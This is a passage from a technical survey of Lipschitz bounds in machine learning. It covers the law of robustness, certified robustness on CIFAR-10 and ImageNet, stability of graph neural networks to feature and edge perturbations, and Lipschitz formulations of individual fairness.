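The theorem makes three main assumptions. The labels must contain some randomness that the inputs do not determine. The parameters must have bounded size, and a small change to them must change the model's output only slightly. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, such as a Gaussian, or from a mixture of a few such distributions. Isoperimetry here means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on almost all inputs, when the inputs have length about 1.

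Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is unlikely to fit random label noise. For one fixed function and n examples in d dimensions, the probability is roughly exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit the noise only if p is at least about nd/L². Equivalently, L must be at least about √(nd/p), which is the law of robustness.

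For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, and for ImageNet it is about 190 billion, roughly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt. The law leaves constants unspecified, and natural images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so these figures are not thresholds that a network must reach.

The law also does not determine the Lipschitz constant of any particular network. It gives only a lower bound, so a network with more than nd parameters can still be extremely steep. It does not apply to a network that does not fit the label noise, and it concerns training error, not accuracy on new images. The fully connected network that fitted CIFAR-10 robustly had roughly 70 million weights, less than half of nd, which is about 150 million. This doesn't contradict the law, because rescaling the images to length 1 would raise the network's constant from 1 to more than 10, and the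 lower bound is only √(150/70), or about 1.5.

### Why robust classifiers need more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed simple data models in which learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. In one model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for an ℓ∞-robust one grows roughly with the square root of the input dimension.

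Prach and Lampert found a much larger gap. In their construction, all inputs except the last are randomly 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last input equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that reads only the last input is always right, but a perturbation of size δ can erase that input. A robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function instead, and each training example gives the function's value at only one combination of inputs. With 1,000 training examples and 16 random inputs, which have 65,536 combinations, any learner must guess on almost all new inputs. Its robust accuracy is therefore below 51% on average, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

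They looked for the same structure in CIFAR-10 using principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of the directions and trained ordinary and 1-Lipschitz networks on what remained:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Certified at 36/255, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
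| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy from directions that contain only 2% of the variance. A robust classifier cannot rely on these directions because small perturbations can overwrite the information in them. This supports the theory's explanation, although CIFAR-10 is far less extreme than the constructed example.

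### Gains from more images

Prach and Lampert also trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, holding total computation fixed. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. More computation without more data helped much less. The logarithmic growth with data cannot continue indefinitely, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened as accuracy approached 100%.

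One possible explanation is that a prediction depends on the few training images nearest to the test image. The chance that the n-th training image becomes one of them falls as 1/n, so the total benefit of adding images grows as log n. The distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour shrinks with n as it would in a space of about 28 dimensions. Prach and Lampert estimate that, at that rate, at least 10³¹ images would be needed to bring this distance close to 1.

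Generated images add less than this pattern predicts. Adding four million to the original 50,000 doubles the dataset more than six times, which at 5 points per doubling would take BRONet past 100%. Its certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points at 36/255 and by 12 at 108/255. Prach and Lampert suggest that the generated images are of lower quality, and they also found that the gains diminish when the model stays the same size.

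The generated images also depend partly on outside data. According to Prach and Lampert, the team behind the best earlier model filtered its generated images with a network trained on 940 million images. Prach and Lampert put the number of generated images at one million, while Lai and colleagues say four million.

On ImageNet, adding two million generated images roughly tripled the training set but raised BRONet's certified accuracy by only 3.1 points. The layer's design mattered even less. In Lai and colleagues' ImageNet tests, logit annealing added 1.3 points at a radius of 36/255, a change of pooling added 0.5 and the BRO layer added another 0.5.

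### Gains from larger networks

LipNeXt shows that a larger network helps when there is enough training data. Without generated images, enlarging the CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy by 2 points at radius 36/255 but lowered it by 2.6 points at radius 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a larger network fits the training images robustly without becoming more robust on new ones. With generated images, doubling the network to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at all three radii.

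On ImageNet, increasing the network from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy by 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 points at radius 1. Hu and colleagues studied scaling in more detail on 400 of the 1,000 classes, at radius 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping after 64 layers. Among networks with one billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

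These comparisons roughly break down the gap on CIFAR-10 between an ordinary network's clean accuracy, 94% in Prach and Lampert's tests, and the 62% that their 1-Lipschitz network certified at 36/255. Better designs and larger networks raised certified accuracy to 73.2%. Adding generated images raised it to 79.2%, and a further doubling in network size raised it to 81.7%, leaving a gap of about 12 points. The order of the steps affects how much each appears to contribute, because increasing network size helps more when there is more data.

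Much less of the gap has closed on ImageNet. LipNeXt's 41.2% is about 41 points below the clean accuracy of the LipsFormer classifier described earlier. Generated images and larger networks have each added only 3 or 4 points, and none of the LipNeXt results use both.

### The maximum norm

Euclidean certificates transfer poorly to the ℓ∞ (maximum) norm because the conversion divides the radius by the square root of the number of inputs. On CIFAR-10, a Euclidean radius of 36/255 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.65/255, which is less than the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image. The usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy has already fallen to 55.8% at 0.42.

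*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that converting Gaussian smoothing certificates in this way has nevertheless given state-of-the-art ℓ∞ results. The conversion is practical only for small radii. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, certifying a radius of eight steps would require the base classifier to give the same answer on about 99.97% of noisy copies.

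Here too, the classes are far enough apart for larger radii. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class in the ℓ∞ norm, which would allow a radius six times the usual one. The choice of layers matters more than this distance. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that networks made from norm-limited linear layers and entrywise activations lose expressive power under ℓ∞ even with two inputs. Layers that sort their inputs or take maxima can avoid this limit.

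## Lipschitz bounds for graph neural networks

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard benchmark dataset, the nodes are research papers, the edges are citations, and the task is to predict each paper's subject. A graph neural network starts with a list of features for each node, such as the words a paper contains, and updates the list by message passing. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' features, combines them and passes the result through a learned function. Information travels one edge per layer, so after L layers a node's output depends on nodes up to L edges away.

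An attacker can change the graph's features or its edges. The bounds from earlier sections apply fairly directly to feature changes, but edge changes need different tools.

### A bound in the node features

Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

H′ = relu(S H W),

where H has one row of features per node. The aggregation matrix S sets how much each node takes from each neighbour. The weight matrix W mixes the features, in the same way at every node.

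Let the size of a feature change be the Euclidean length of the changes at all the nodes put together. Multiplying by S enlarges it by a factor of at most ‖S‖, multiplying by W by at most ‖W‖, and the ReLU never enlarges it. After L layers, the Lipschitz bound is therefore

‖S‖ᴸ · ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖,

where every norm is a spectral norm. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) proves the same rule for one layer with Frobenius norms, which is valid but much looser. If 2,500 nodes each keep only their own features, S is the identity matrix, with spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 50.

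### A star with nine leaves

The choice of S matters because ‖S‖ enters the bound once per layer. Sum aggregation adds up the neighbours' features, and mean aggregation averages them. Symmetric normalisation divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. In a star graph with one central node joined to nine leaves, this divisor is √(9 × 1) = 3 for every edge.

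| Aggregation | Centre receives | Each leaf receives | Norm of S under ℓ2 | Norm of S under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | sum of the leaves | the centre's value | 3 | 9 |
| Mean | average of the leaves | the centre's value | 3 | 1 |
| Symmetric | a third of the sum | a third of the centre's value | 1 | 3 |

Mean aggregation can amplify a change even though each output is an average. A change of 1 at the centre changes all nine leaves by 1, which gives a total change of Euclidean length 3. The standard GCN uses symmetric normalisation and also counts each node among its own neighbours. Counting nodes this way changes the Euclidean norms to 4 for sum aggregation, 1.59 for mean aggregation and 1 for symmetric normalisation. Symmetric normalisation gives a Euclidean norm of at most 1 on any graph, so the bound reduces to the product of the weight norms.

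A bound for the whole graph can hide large differences between nodes. If δ_v is the change to node v's features, node u's output changes by at most

‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_L‖ · Σ (Sᴸ)_{uv} ‖δ_v‖, over all nodes v,

where (Sᴸ)_{uv} adds up the weights of all walks of L steps between u and v. Suppose an attacker may change every node of the star by up to r. With one symmetrically normalised layer and a weight norm of 1, the centre's output can change by 3r but a leaf's by only r/3.

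*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) also considers nodes individually in its proof for GCNs. It then applies Markov's inequality, which states that the probability of a non-negative quantity exceeding t is at most its average divided by t. With a Lipschitz bound K and perturbations up to size ε, the probability that the output changes by more than t is therefore at most Kε/t. If K holds for every such perturbation, the Lipschitz bound alone is stronger, because it rules out any change larger than Kε.

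### Keeping the layers together

Mean aggregation on the star also shows how much the product of the layers' norms can overstate the norm of their composition. The first round copies the centre's value to nine leaves, and the second gives the centre the average of those copies, which is the value it started with. The two rounds together have norm 1, although the product of their norms is 9. After ten rounds the norm is still 1, but the product is 59,049.

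Multiplying the layers' matrices before taking the norm would capture this, but it does not give a valid bound in general. Network A from the first section computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but the product of its two weight matrices is zero. Positive and negative weights can cancel in the product and make it small, but they no longer cancel in the network when a ReLU switches off one of the two terms.

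Non-negative weights remove this problem. Switching units off can then only lower the entries of the Jacobian, and lowering the entries of a non-negative matrix never raises its spectral norm. The largest norm therefore occurs with every unit on, and large positive inputs produce that pattern. For a GCN with non-negative weights and a non-negative S, the exact Lipschitz constant is

‖Sᴸ‖ · ‖W₁W₂ ⋯ W_L‖.

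In the first section's composition example, the second layer undoes the first. A graph neural network with those weights and symmetric normalisation has a product bound of 4 but an exact Lipschitz constant of 1. Spectral normalisation would halve both weight matrices to satisfy a limit of 1, which would reduce the exact constant to only 1/4.

Some layers give a node's own features separate weights, computing relu(HW₀ + SHW₁). If S is symmetric, it multiplies each of its eigenvectors by an eigenvalue λ, so before the ReLU the layer applies the matrix W₀ + λW₁ to the component of the features along that eigenvector. In the non-negative case, the largest eigenvalue gives the largest norm, so the network's Lipschitz constant is the norm of the product of the layers' matrices W₀ + λW₁ at that eigenvalue.

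A layer on 2,500 nodes with 16 features in and out is a linear map with 1.6 billion entries, while its weight matrix W has 256. Working with small matrices like W instead of the full map therefore reduces memory by a factor equal to the square of the number of nodes. *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint* (Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues, 2024) uses graph spectral theory to derive a tight Lipschitz constant that is practical to compute, and reports a saving of this size.

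They then train under a limit on that constant, updating one block of weights at a time. This makes the problem easier because, with the other layers fixed, the limit has the form ‖AWB‖ ≤ c, which is convex in W. After each update, an iterative algorithm projects the weights back onto the allowed set. *Stable Fair Graph Representation Learning with Lipschitz Constraint* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of training for a fair graph network.

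If a graph neural network's weights are all non-negative, raising an input can never lower an output, so the network cannot compute how much a node differs from its neighbours. That difference may be what distinguishes, for example, a fraudulent account from ordinary ones.

### Other training methods against feature attacks

A layer can combine features from nodes more than one edge apart by using a graph filter, a weighted sum of powers of S such as h₀I + h₁S + h₂S². The filter multiplies the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by the frequency response h(λ) = h₀ + h₁λ + h₂λ². For a symmetric S, the filter's exact Euclidean constant is the largest absolute response over the eigenvalues. Under sum aggregation, the star's eigenvalues are 3, 0 and −3. The filter I − S²/9 has responses 0, 1 and 0 at these eigenvalues, so its constant is 1, while adding the norms of its two terms gives an upper bound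 of 2.

*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints* (Arghal, Lei and Bidokhti, 2021) limits this response in every filter during training, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of the limits. If the graph can change, so can its eigenvalues, and the limit has to hold over a continuous range of λ. The algorithm enforces it only at sampled points, so the guarantee is probabilistic, and an attacker might look for graphs that the samples missed.

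In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) study expected robustness, an average-case counterpart to the usual worst-case definition. They link it to how close the weight matrices are to orthonormal, and propose GCORN, a GCN variant built on orthonormal weight matrices. They report that GCORN outperforms the available defences on several real-world datasets. Juvina and colleagues report that their constrained network is effective on several node classification datasets. Both results concern attacks on features.

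### LipschitzNorm for graph attention

A graph attention network (GAT) computes the aggregation weights from the features, using a softmax over each node's neighbours. S then changes with the input, so the bound above no longer applies. As in transformers, a small feature change can shift attention weight between neighbours whose values are far apart.

*Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks* (Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux, 2021) bounds the attention layer's derivative by a sum of two terms. The first is the Frobenius norm of the attention weights. For m outputs that each average n inputs, this norm ranges from √(m/n), when the weights are uniform, to √m, when each output puts all its weight on one input. The second term is proportional to the largest input vector norm times the slope of the score function, so it is unbounded when the inputs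 are unbounded.

Their method, LipschitzNorm, controls both terms by dividing the scores. If q is the learned vector that scores the neighbours, neighbour j's score becomes

q · x_j / (‖q‖ · max ‖x_k‖), with the maximum over the node's neighbours.

Multiplying all the features by 100 now leaves the scores unchanged, and every score lies between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz constant is then at most

e · √(m/n) + √8,

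which is about 5.55 when m equals n and 3.73 for one output with nine neighbours. A similar rule for transformers divides the product of queries and keys by the product of the two largest among three norms, those of the queries, keys and values. The bound there is about 10.6 when m equals n.

Limiting the scores also limits how much a node can favour one neighbour. With scores between −1 and 1, no neighbour gets more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another, so a node with 100 neighbours can give at most 7% of its attention to any one of them. Dasoulas and colleagues consider this range a good trade-off between peaked weights and a small Lipschitz constant.

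On graphs, the program takes the maximum separately for each node, so it bounds one node's output at a time. A bound on the whole layer needs an extra factor for overlap, as it did for max-pooling. A node that appears in d neighbourhoods can influence d outputs, which multiplies the bound by up to √d.

The measured benefit is in training deep networks. In a 20-layer GAT on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights reached about 10⁸ within 100 epochs without LipschitzNorm but stayed stable with it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for deep GATs on Cora and PubMed, a set of medical papers.

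| GAT version | Cora, 15 layers | Cora, 30 layers | PubMed, 15 layers | PubMed, 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.2 | 29.5 | 68.9 | 28.2 |
| Residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.4 | 67.2 |
| Both | 80.2 | 69.4 | 77.3 | 68.7 |

None of these beats a two-layer GCN, which scored 82.5% on Cora and 77.9% on PubMed. Depth helps only when the useful information is far away in the graph. Dasoulas and colleagues created that situation by deleting the features of every unlabelled node. The best plain GAT then had four layers and reached 65.3% on Cora and 63.1% on PubMed. With LipschitzNorm, the best network had 11 layers on Cora, where it reached 75.3%, and 15 layers on PubMed, where it reached 73.3%. On CiteSeer, a third citation dataset, another normalisation called PairNorm scored slightly higher than LipschitzNorm, at 51.7% against 50.9%.

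These experiments don't test resistance to attacks, and the proved bound would be little help there because, even without the factor for overlap, a bound of 5.55 per layer multiplies to about 10²² over 30 layers.

### What an added edge can do

Fan and Chen, in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, list the usual attacks on graph networks as adding or removing edges, injecting nodes and modifying features. A Lipschitz bound in the features treats S as fixed, so it applies only to attacks that modify features.

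A bound for edge changes has to include the size of the features. For example, a layer might add each node's own features to those of its neighbours, in a graph of two unconnected nodes with features 0 and 100. Without an edge, S is the identity and the bound for feature changes is 1. Adding an edge changes the first node's output from 0 to 100, although no feature has changed. If the second feature were a million, the output would change by a million.

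For a GCN without biases, whose aggregation and weight norms are all at most 1, replacing S with S′ changes the output by at most

L · ‖S′ − S‖ · ‖X‖,

where L is the number of layers and X contains the input features. Each layer adds an error of at most ‖S′ − S‖ · ‖X‖ and passes on the earlier errors without enlarging them.

The size of ‖S′ − S‖ depends on which nodes the new edge connects. Under the standard GCN's normalisation, adding an edge between two isolated nodes gives a norm of 1. Adding one between two nodes with 98 neighbours each gives at most about 0.02, because each node already averages over many others.

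The effect of an edge change also depends on the node features. If two isolated nodes both have feature 1, joining them changes nothing, since each node then averages two equal values. If the features are 1 and −1, both outputs become 0. A worst-case bound over all features cannot distinguish these cases. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) develops a probabilistic theory in which the effect depends on how the features of different nodes correlate, and uses it to build Prob-PGD, an attack that searches for the most damaging edge changes by gradient steps.

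*SEA* (2025) describes an effective attack that slightly adjusts the weights of a small share of existing edges, which is harder to detect than adding or removing edges.

*AdvSynGNN* (2026) assumes that its network is Lipschitz in the aggregation matrix. It then shows that the loss under attack exceeds the clean loss by at most an amount proportional to the Lipschitz constant, and concludes that adversarial training controls this constant. The bound does not support that conclusion. A small constant guarantees a small gap between the two losses, but the gap on the training graphs can also be small when the constant is large.

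*Verifying Message-Passing Neural Networks via Topology-Based Bounds Tightening* (Hojny et al., 2024) uses branch-and-cut optimisation, which is related to the exact search methods described earlier, to get a definite answer about a particular graph. The verifier covers attacks that both add and remove edges, and it uses the graph's structure to narrow the range of values each unit can take. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) instead proposes repairing the graph before using it.

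### Integral Lipschitz filters

In *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019), Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro analyze edge changes through a filter's frequency response h(λ). They call the filter Lipschitz if h is a Lipschitz function of λ. This limits how quickly the response varies with the eigenvalue λ, whereas the filter's Lipschitz constant with respect to the node features depends only on how large the response is. Changing the edges shifts the eigenvalues, and a response that varies slowly changes little when they shift.

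They prove that such filters are stable to absolute changes in the graph, but warn that this can mislead. An absolute change of 1 is tiny if the edge weights are around 1,000 and overwhelming if they are around 0.01. *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) therefore measures changes relative to the graph. If every edge weight grows by 1%, every eigenvalue also grows by 1%, so an eigenvalue of 100 moves a hundred times as far as an eigenvalue of 1. The response has to be correspondingly flatter at large eigenvalues. An integral Lipschitz filter satisfies

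|h(λ₁) − h(λ₂)| ≤ C · |λ₁ − λ₂| / (½|λ₁ + λ₂|),

and C then controls how much a relative change in the graph can alter the filter's output. A network of such filters with 1-Lipschitz activations is stable too, although the error accumulates over its layers.

This flatness makes signals at large eigenvalues hard to tell apart. The filter's responses at eigenvalues 1 and 2 can differ by up to 0.67C, but those at 100 and 101 can differ by only about 0.01C. *Graph Neural Networks* (2020) argues that activations ease the problem. Applying a ReLU at each node spreads a signal from large eigenvalues across the spectrum, so the next layer's filters can distinguish such signals at small eigenvalues.

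The theory describes small distortions of an existing graph better than new edges. A relative change has the form ES + SE, where E is a small matrix. If two nodes have no edges at all, their rows and columns in S are zero, so the entry joining them in ES + SE is zero for every E, and no relative perturbation can connect them.

Some guarantees also weaken as the graph grows. For random changes to the graph, the constant in *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks to Stochastic Perturbations* (2021) is nαC², where n is the number of nodes, C is the filter's constant and α is either 2 or the largest number of neighbours. With 1,000 nodes, C = 1 and α = 2, the constant is 2,000.

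*Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators* (2024) limits the constants in perturbation bounds during training. Its networks combine several graphs on the same nodes, for example to recommend films. One of its tests adds random Gaussian noise to the graphs, which is a much weaker challenge than an adversarially chosen perturbation.

### A distance between graphs

Another way to include edge changes is to define the Lipschitz condition with a distance between whole graphs, much as edit distance is used for text. *Tree Mover's Distance* (2022) bases its distance on message passing. For each node, it builds a tree with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on, with one more level than the network has layers. The distance is the smallest total difference between matched trees, over all ways of matching one graph's trees to the other's. Blank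 trees stand in for missing ones, and the difference between two trees is the difference between their features, weighted by level. The proof works down through the levels and multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants, so the result is again a product bound, with input change measured by this distance.

The two nodes with features 0 and 100 show how this covers an added edge. Without the edge, each tree is a single root. With it, the first tree has a branch with feature 100 and the second has a branch with feature 0. If every level has weight 1, matching these branches with blank ones gives a distance of 100 + 0 = 100. If a one-layer network adds each node's feature to its neighbour's and then sums the two results, adding the edge raises its output from 100 to 200, which is the largest change the distance allows.

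The distance therefore accounts for feature size, unlike a count of changed edges. It also grows quickly with depth, because an edge appears, possibly many times, in the tree of every node within reach. Certifying a prediction against one added edge still requires finding the largest distance over all the edges an attacker could add.

### When nodes become indistinguishable

A network can meet any of these bounds by shrinking all differences between its inputs. On graphs, aggregation already shrinks the differences between nodes, an effect called oversmoothing. In the nine-leaf star, one layer of the standard GCN's aggregation halves the difference between any two leaves, so after ten layers the difference is 1/1,024 of its original size, even if the weights preserve all lengths. Limiting each weight norm to 0.25 shrinks it by a further factor of about a million. A final layer could enlarge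 the difference again, but only by raising the Lipschitz constant.

This is a reason to prefer orthonormal weights, as in GCORN, to contractive ones. *A General Recipe for Contractive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) instead regularises singular values to make each update contractive, in order to improve stability and generalisation. Contraction improves robustness only if it shrinks the effect of perturbations more than it shrinks the margins between classes.

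A deep graph neural network can still perform well under tight Lipschitz bounds if it has residual connections. *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) capped the Lipschitz bound of each layer at 4, 1 or 0.25. With the two tighter caps, test accuracy stayed fairly constant up to 512 layers. A 64-layer GCN with residual connections and a cap of 0.25 reached 100% training accuracy on Cora, CiteSeer and Chameleon, and learned faster than with the looser caps. The residual connections carry each node's own features past the aggregation, so the nodes remained distinguishable.

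A different remedy is to also require a lower bound, so that the distance between two outputs is always at least a fixed fraction of the distance between their inputs. According to *FSW-GNN*, standard message-passing networks have no such bound and can map two graphs to almost identical outputs even when the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a classical procedure for telling graphs apart, separates them. FSW-GNN satisfies both bounds, using distances that match what this test can detect. However, the lower bound also prevents the network from ignoring changes to the graph that are irrelevant to the label.

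## Lipschitz conditions as a test of fairness

A robustness certificate compares an input with a slightly altered copy. Individual fairness applies the same inequality to two different people and requires a model to treat them alike if they are alike in the ways that matter for the decision.

### The individual-fairness condition

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues wrote this requirement as

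D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for all individuals x and y.

M(x) lists the model's probabilities of giving person x each possible outcome, and D is a distance between two such lists. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan, D is the difference between the two probabilities of approval. The metric d measures how different two people are for the purpose of this decision. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

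This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1. Allowing a constant of 2 would have the same effect as doubling every distance, so the choice of metric also determines how strict the condition is.

A fixed cutoff usually violates the condition. If a lender approves every applicant with a score above 0.5, applicants with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 get opposite decisions, however similar they are. To satisfy the condition, the lender would have to decide at random near the cutoff, with a probability of approval that rises gradually with the score. Most of the methods below limit differences between scores, but not between decisions later made by applying a cutoff to those scores.

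A model that gives everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so it is useless as the only goal. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. For a finite list of people, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently.

### The choice of metric

Suppose a lender scores applicants by 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ measures repayment history and x₂ measures the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood. Under the Euclidean metric, the score's Lipschitz constant is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the score satisfies the condition. A regulator might decide that neighbourhood should count for only a tenth as much and use

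d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (0.1(x₂ − y₂))²).

The same score then has a Lipschitz constant of √(0.6² + 8²), or about 8.0. Two applicants who differ only by 1 in neighbourhood wealth get scores 0.8 apart, but the regulator's metric allows a gap of only 0.1. If the weight on repayment history stays at 0.6, the weight on neighbourhood wealth must fall from 0.8 to 0.08.

The same model can have different Lipschitz constants under different metrics, so the ethical judgement is in the choice of metric. A small constant under a badly chosen metric shows only that the model gives similar outputs for people who are close under that metric. The choice of units also matters. Many programs divide each feature by its standard deviation before training, and a Euclidean bound on the rescaled features then treats one standard deviation of income as equivalent to one of age, which few people would defend on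 moral grounds.

The methods from earlier sections apply once someone has chosen a metric of the form d(x, y) = ‖A(x − y)‖. If g is a 1-Lipschitz network, g(Ax) satisfies the condition for every pair of people, because the outputs for x and y differ by at most ‖Ax − Ay‖ = d(x, y). In the lender's case, A multiplies the neighbourhood feature by 0.1 and leaves repayment history unchanged. For an existing network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K and an invertible A, the product bound becomes ‖W₁A⁻¹‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

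If A multiplies a feature by zero, g(Ax) cannot use that feature, but it can still use others that reveal the same information. For example, a metric that ignores ethnicity but gives full weight to neighbourhood lets the model treat two ethnic groups differently if they live in different neighbourhoods.

Dwork and colleagues leave the metric to be decided outside the algorithm. Jia, Zhang and Vosoughi (2024), in *Aligning Relational Learning with Lipschitz Fairness*, acknowledge that stakeholders may disagree about who is similar to whom.

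### When individual fairness gives equal group outcomes

Group fairness compares statistics between demographic groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates. According to *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025), group fairness is the most popular notion of fairness in research on graphs.

The individual condition limits the gap between groups if their members are similar under the metric. Suppose three applicants in one group have qualifications 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, three in another have 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and d is the difference in qualifications. Each applicant can be paired with one in the other group who is only 0.1 away, so the chances of approval within each pair differ by at most 0.1. The groups' average approval rates therefore also differ by at most 0.1.

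The average distance under the best possible pairing is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. As described earlier, this is also the largest difference that any 1-Lipschitz function can have between its average outputs on two distributions. Dwork and colleagues used it to show when the individual condition implies approximate demographic parity. In this example, a model that approves each person with probability equal to their qualification reaches the limit, with approval rates of 0.4 and 0.5.

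The two kinds of fairness conflict when the groups are far apart. If the second group's qualifications are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, the Wasserstein distance is 0.4, and the same model produces approval rates of 0.4 and 0.8. The lender could equalise the rates by adding 0.4 to the qualifications of everyone in the first group. But each group has a member with a qualification of 0.6, and these two people would have approval chances of 1.0 and 0.6 even though the distance between them is zero. If the lender instead uses one rule for everyone and never gives a better-qualified applicant a lower chance, it can equalise the rates only by giving all six people the same chance.

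Someone who thinks past discrimination lowered the first group's measured qualifications could reject the metric instead. A metric that compares people by their rank within their own group puts 0.2 in the first group at distance zero from 0.6 in the second, 0.4 from 0.8, and 0.6 from 1.0. The Wasserstein distance between the groups is then zero, and individual fairness implies exact parity. Much of the apparent conflict between individual and group fairness is therefore a disagreement about which differences between people are legitimate.

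Parity doesn't imply individual fairness either. A lender that approves the strongest half of one group and the weakest half of the other has equal approval rates, but it treats many similar applicants in opposite ways.

### Certificates for pairs of people

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) defines similarity with a logical rule instead of a metric. For example, two applicants might count as similar if they differ only in gender and by at most a few years in age. This suits categories such as occupation, for which a numerical distance would be arbitrary.

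Their method divides the work between a data producer and a data consumer. The producer trains an encoder that places similar people close together, then computes the radius of a ball around each person's encoding that contains the encodings of everyone similar to them. The consumer trains a classifier on the encodings and checks whether its prediction stays the same throughout that ball. If so, everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. Both calculations use mixed-integer programs like those in exact Lipschitz computation. A follow-up from the same research group extends the method to images and uses randomised smoothing, so its certificates hold with high probability, not with certainty.

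These certificates cover final decisions, so they avoid the problem with cutoffs. But they cannot cover everyone unless there is a gap in the population. If Ann is similar to Ben and Ben is similar to Cara, certificates for Ann and Ben mean that all three must get the same decision. With certificates for everyone, a long enough chain of similar people would require the same decision for everybody, so some people near the decision boundary cannot have one.

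Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, certify all pairs at once. For a chosen ε, they look for a δ such that

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ whenever d(x, y) ≤ ε.

The method feeds two inputs at most ε apart through two copies of the network and maximises the difference between the outputs. It replaces each activation function with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, so a mixed-integer solver returns a value that is never below the true maximum. The metric can weight features differently, as the regulator's does. For the lender's score and ε = 0.1, the exact δ is 0.1 under the Euclidean metric and about 0.80 under the regulator's.

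A Lipschitz bound L gives δ = Lε for every ε at once, while this method needs a new calculation for each ε but may give a smaller δ. If two people are more than ε apart and every point on the line between them is a valid input, the method's guarantee applies to each step of length ε along the line, so their outputs differ by at most δ times the number of steps. The guarantee doesn't become stronger for people closer than ε, so two almost identical people could still get outputs δ apart.

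Networks of the form g(Ax), with g built from 1-Lipschitz layers, need no solver because their design guarantees the condition. Solvers work on networks trained without such constraints, but the computation required limits them to fairly small networks.

### Individual fairness on graphs

InFoRM, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts from a Lipschitz-type condition on the nodes of a graph. If S_ij is the similarity between nodes i and j, and Y_i and Y_j are their outputs, it penalises the sum of

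S_ij · ‖Y_i − Y_j‖² over all pairs of nodes.

Similar pairs add the most to the penalty when their outputs differ. But the penalty limits only the total across pairs, so it can be small even if the model treats the two members of one similar pair very differently.

REDRESS (Dong et al., 2021) replaces the Lipschitz condition with a condition on rankings. If node i is more similar to j than to k in the input, then i's output should also be more similar to j's than to k's. Training combines the usual loss with one that penalises differences between the two rankings. Using rankings avoids having to decide how large an output difference a given input difference justifies, but it sets no limit on how differently the model may treat two similar people.

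*Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) introduces NIFTY, which trains a network to give a person's node nearly the same representation when its attributes change slightly at random or when its sensitive attribute changes. NIFTY also normalises each layer's weights using the layer's Lipschitz constant. The corresponding metric puts a person at distance zero from a copy of them with a different sensitive attribute. As with the lender's metric, this doesn't stop the network from using other features that reveal the sensitive attribute.

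### JacoLip's theorem and penalty

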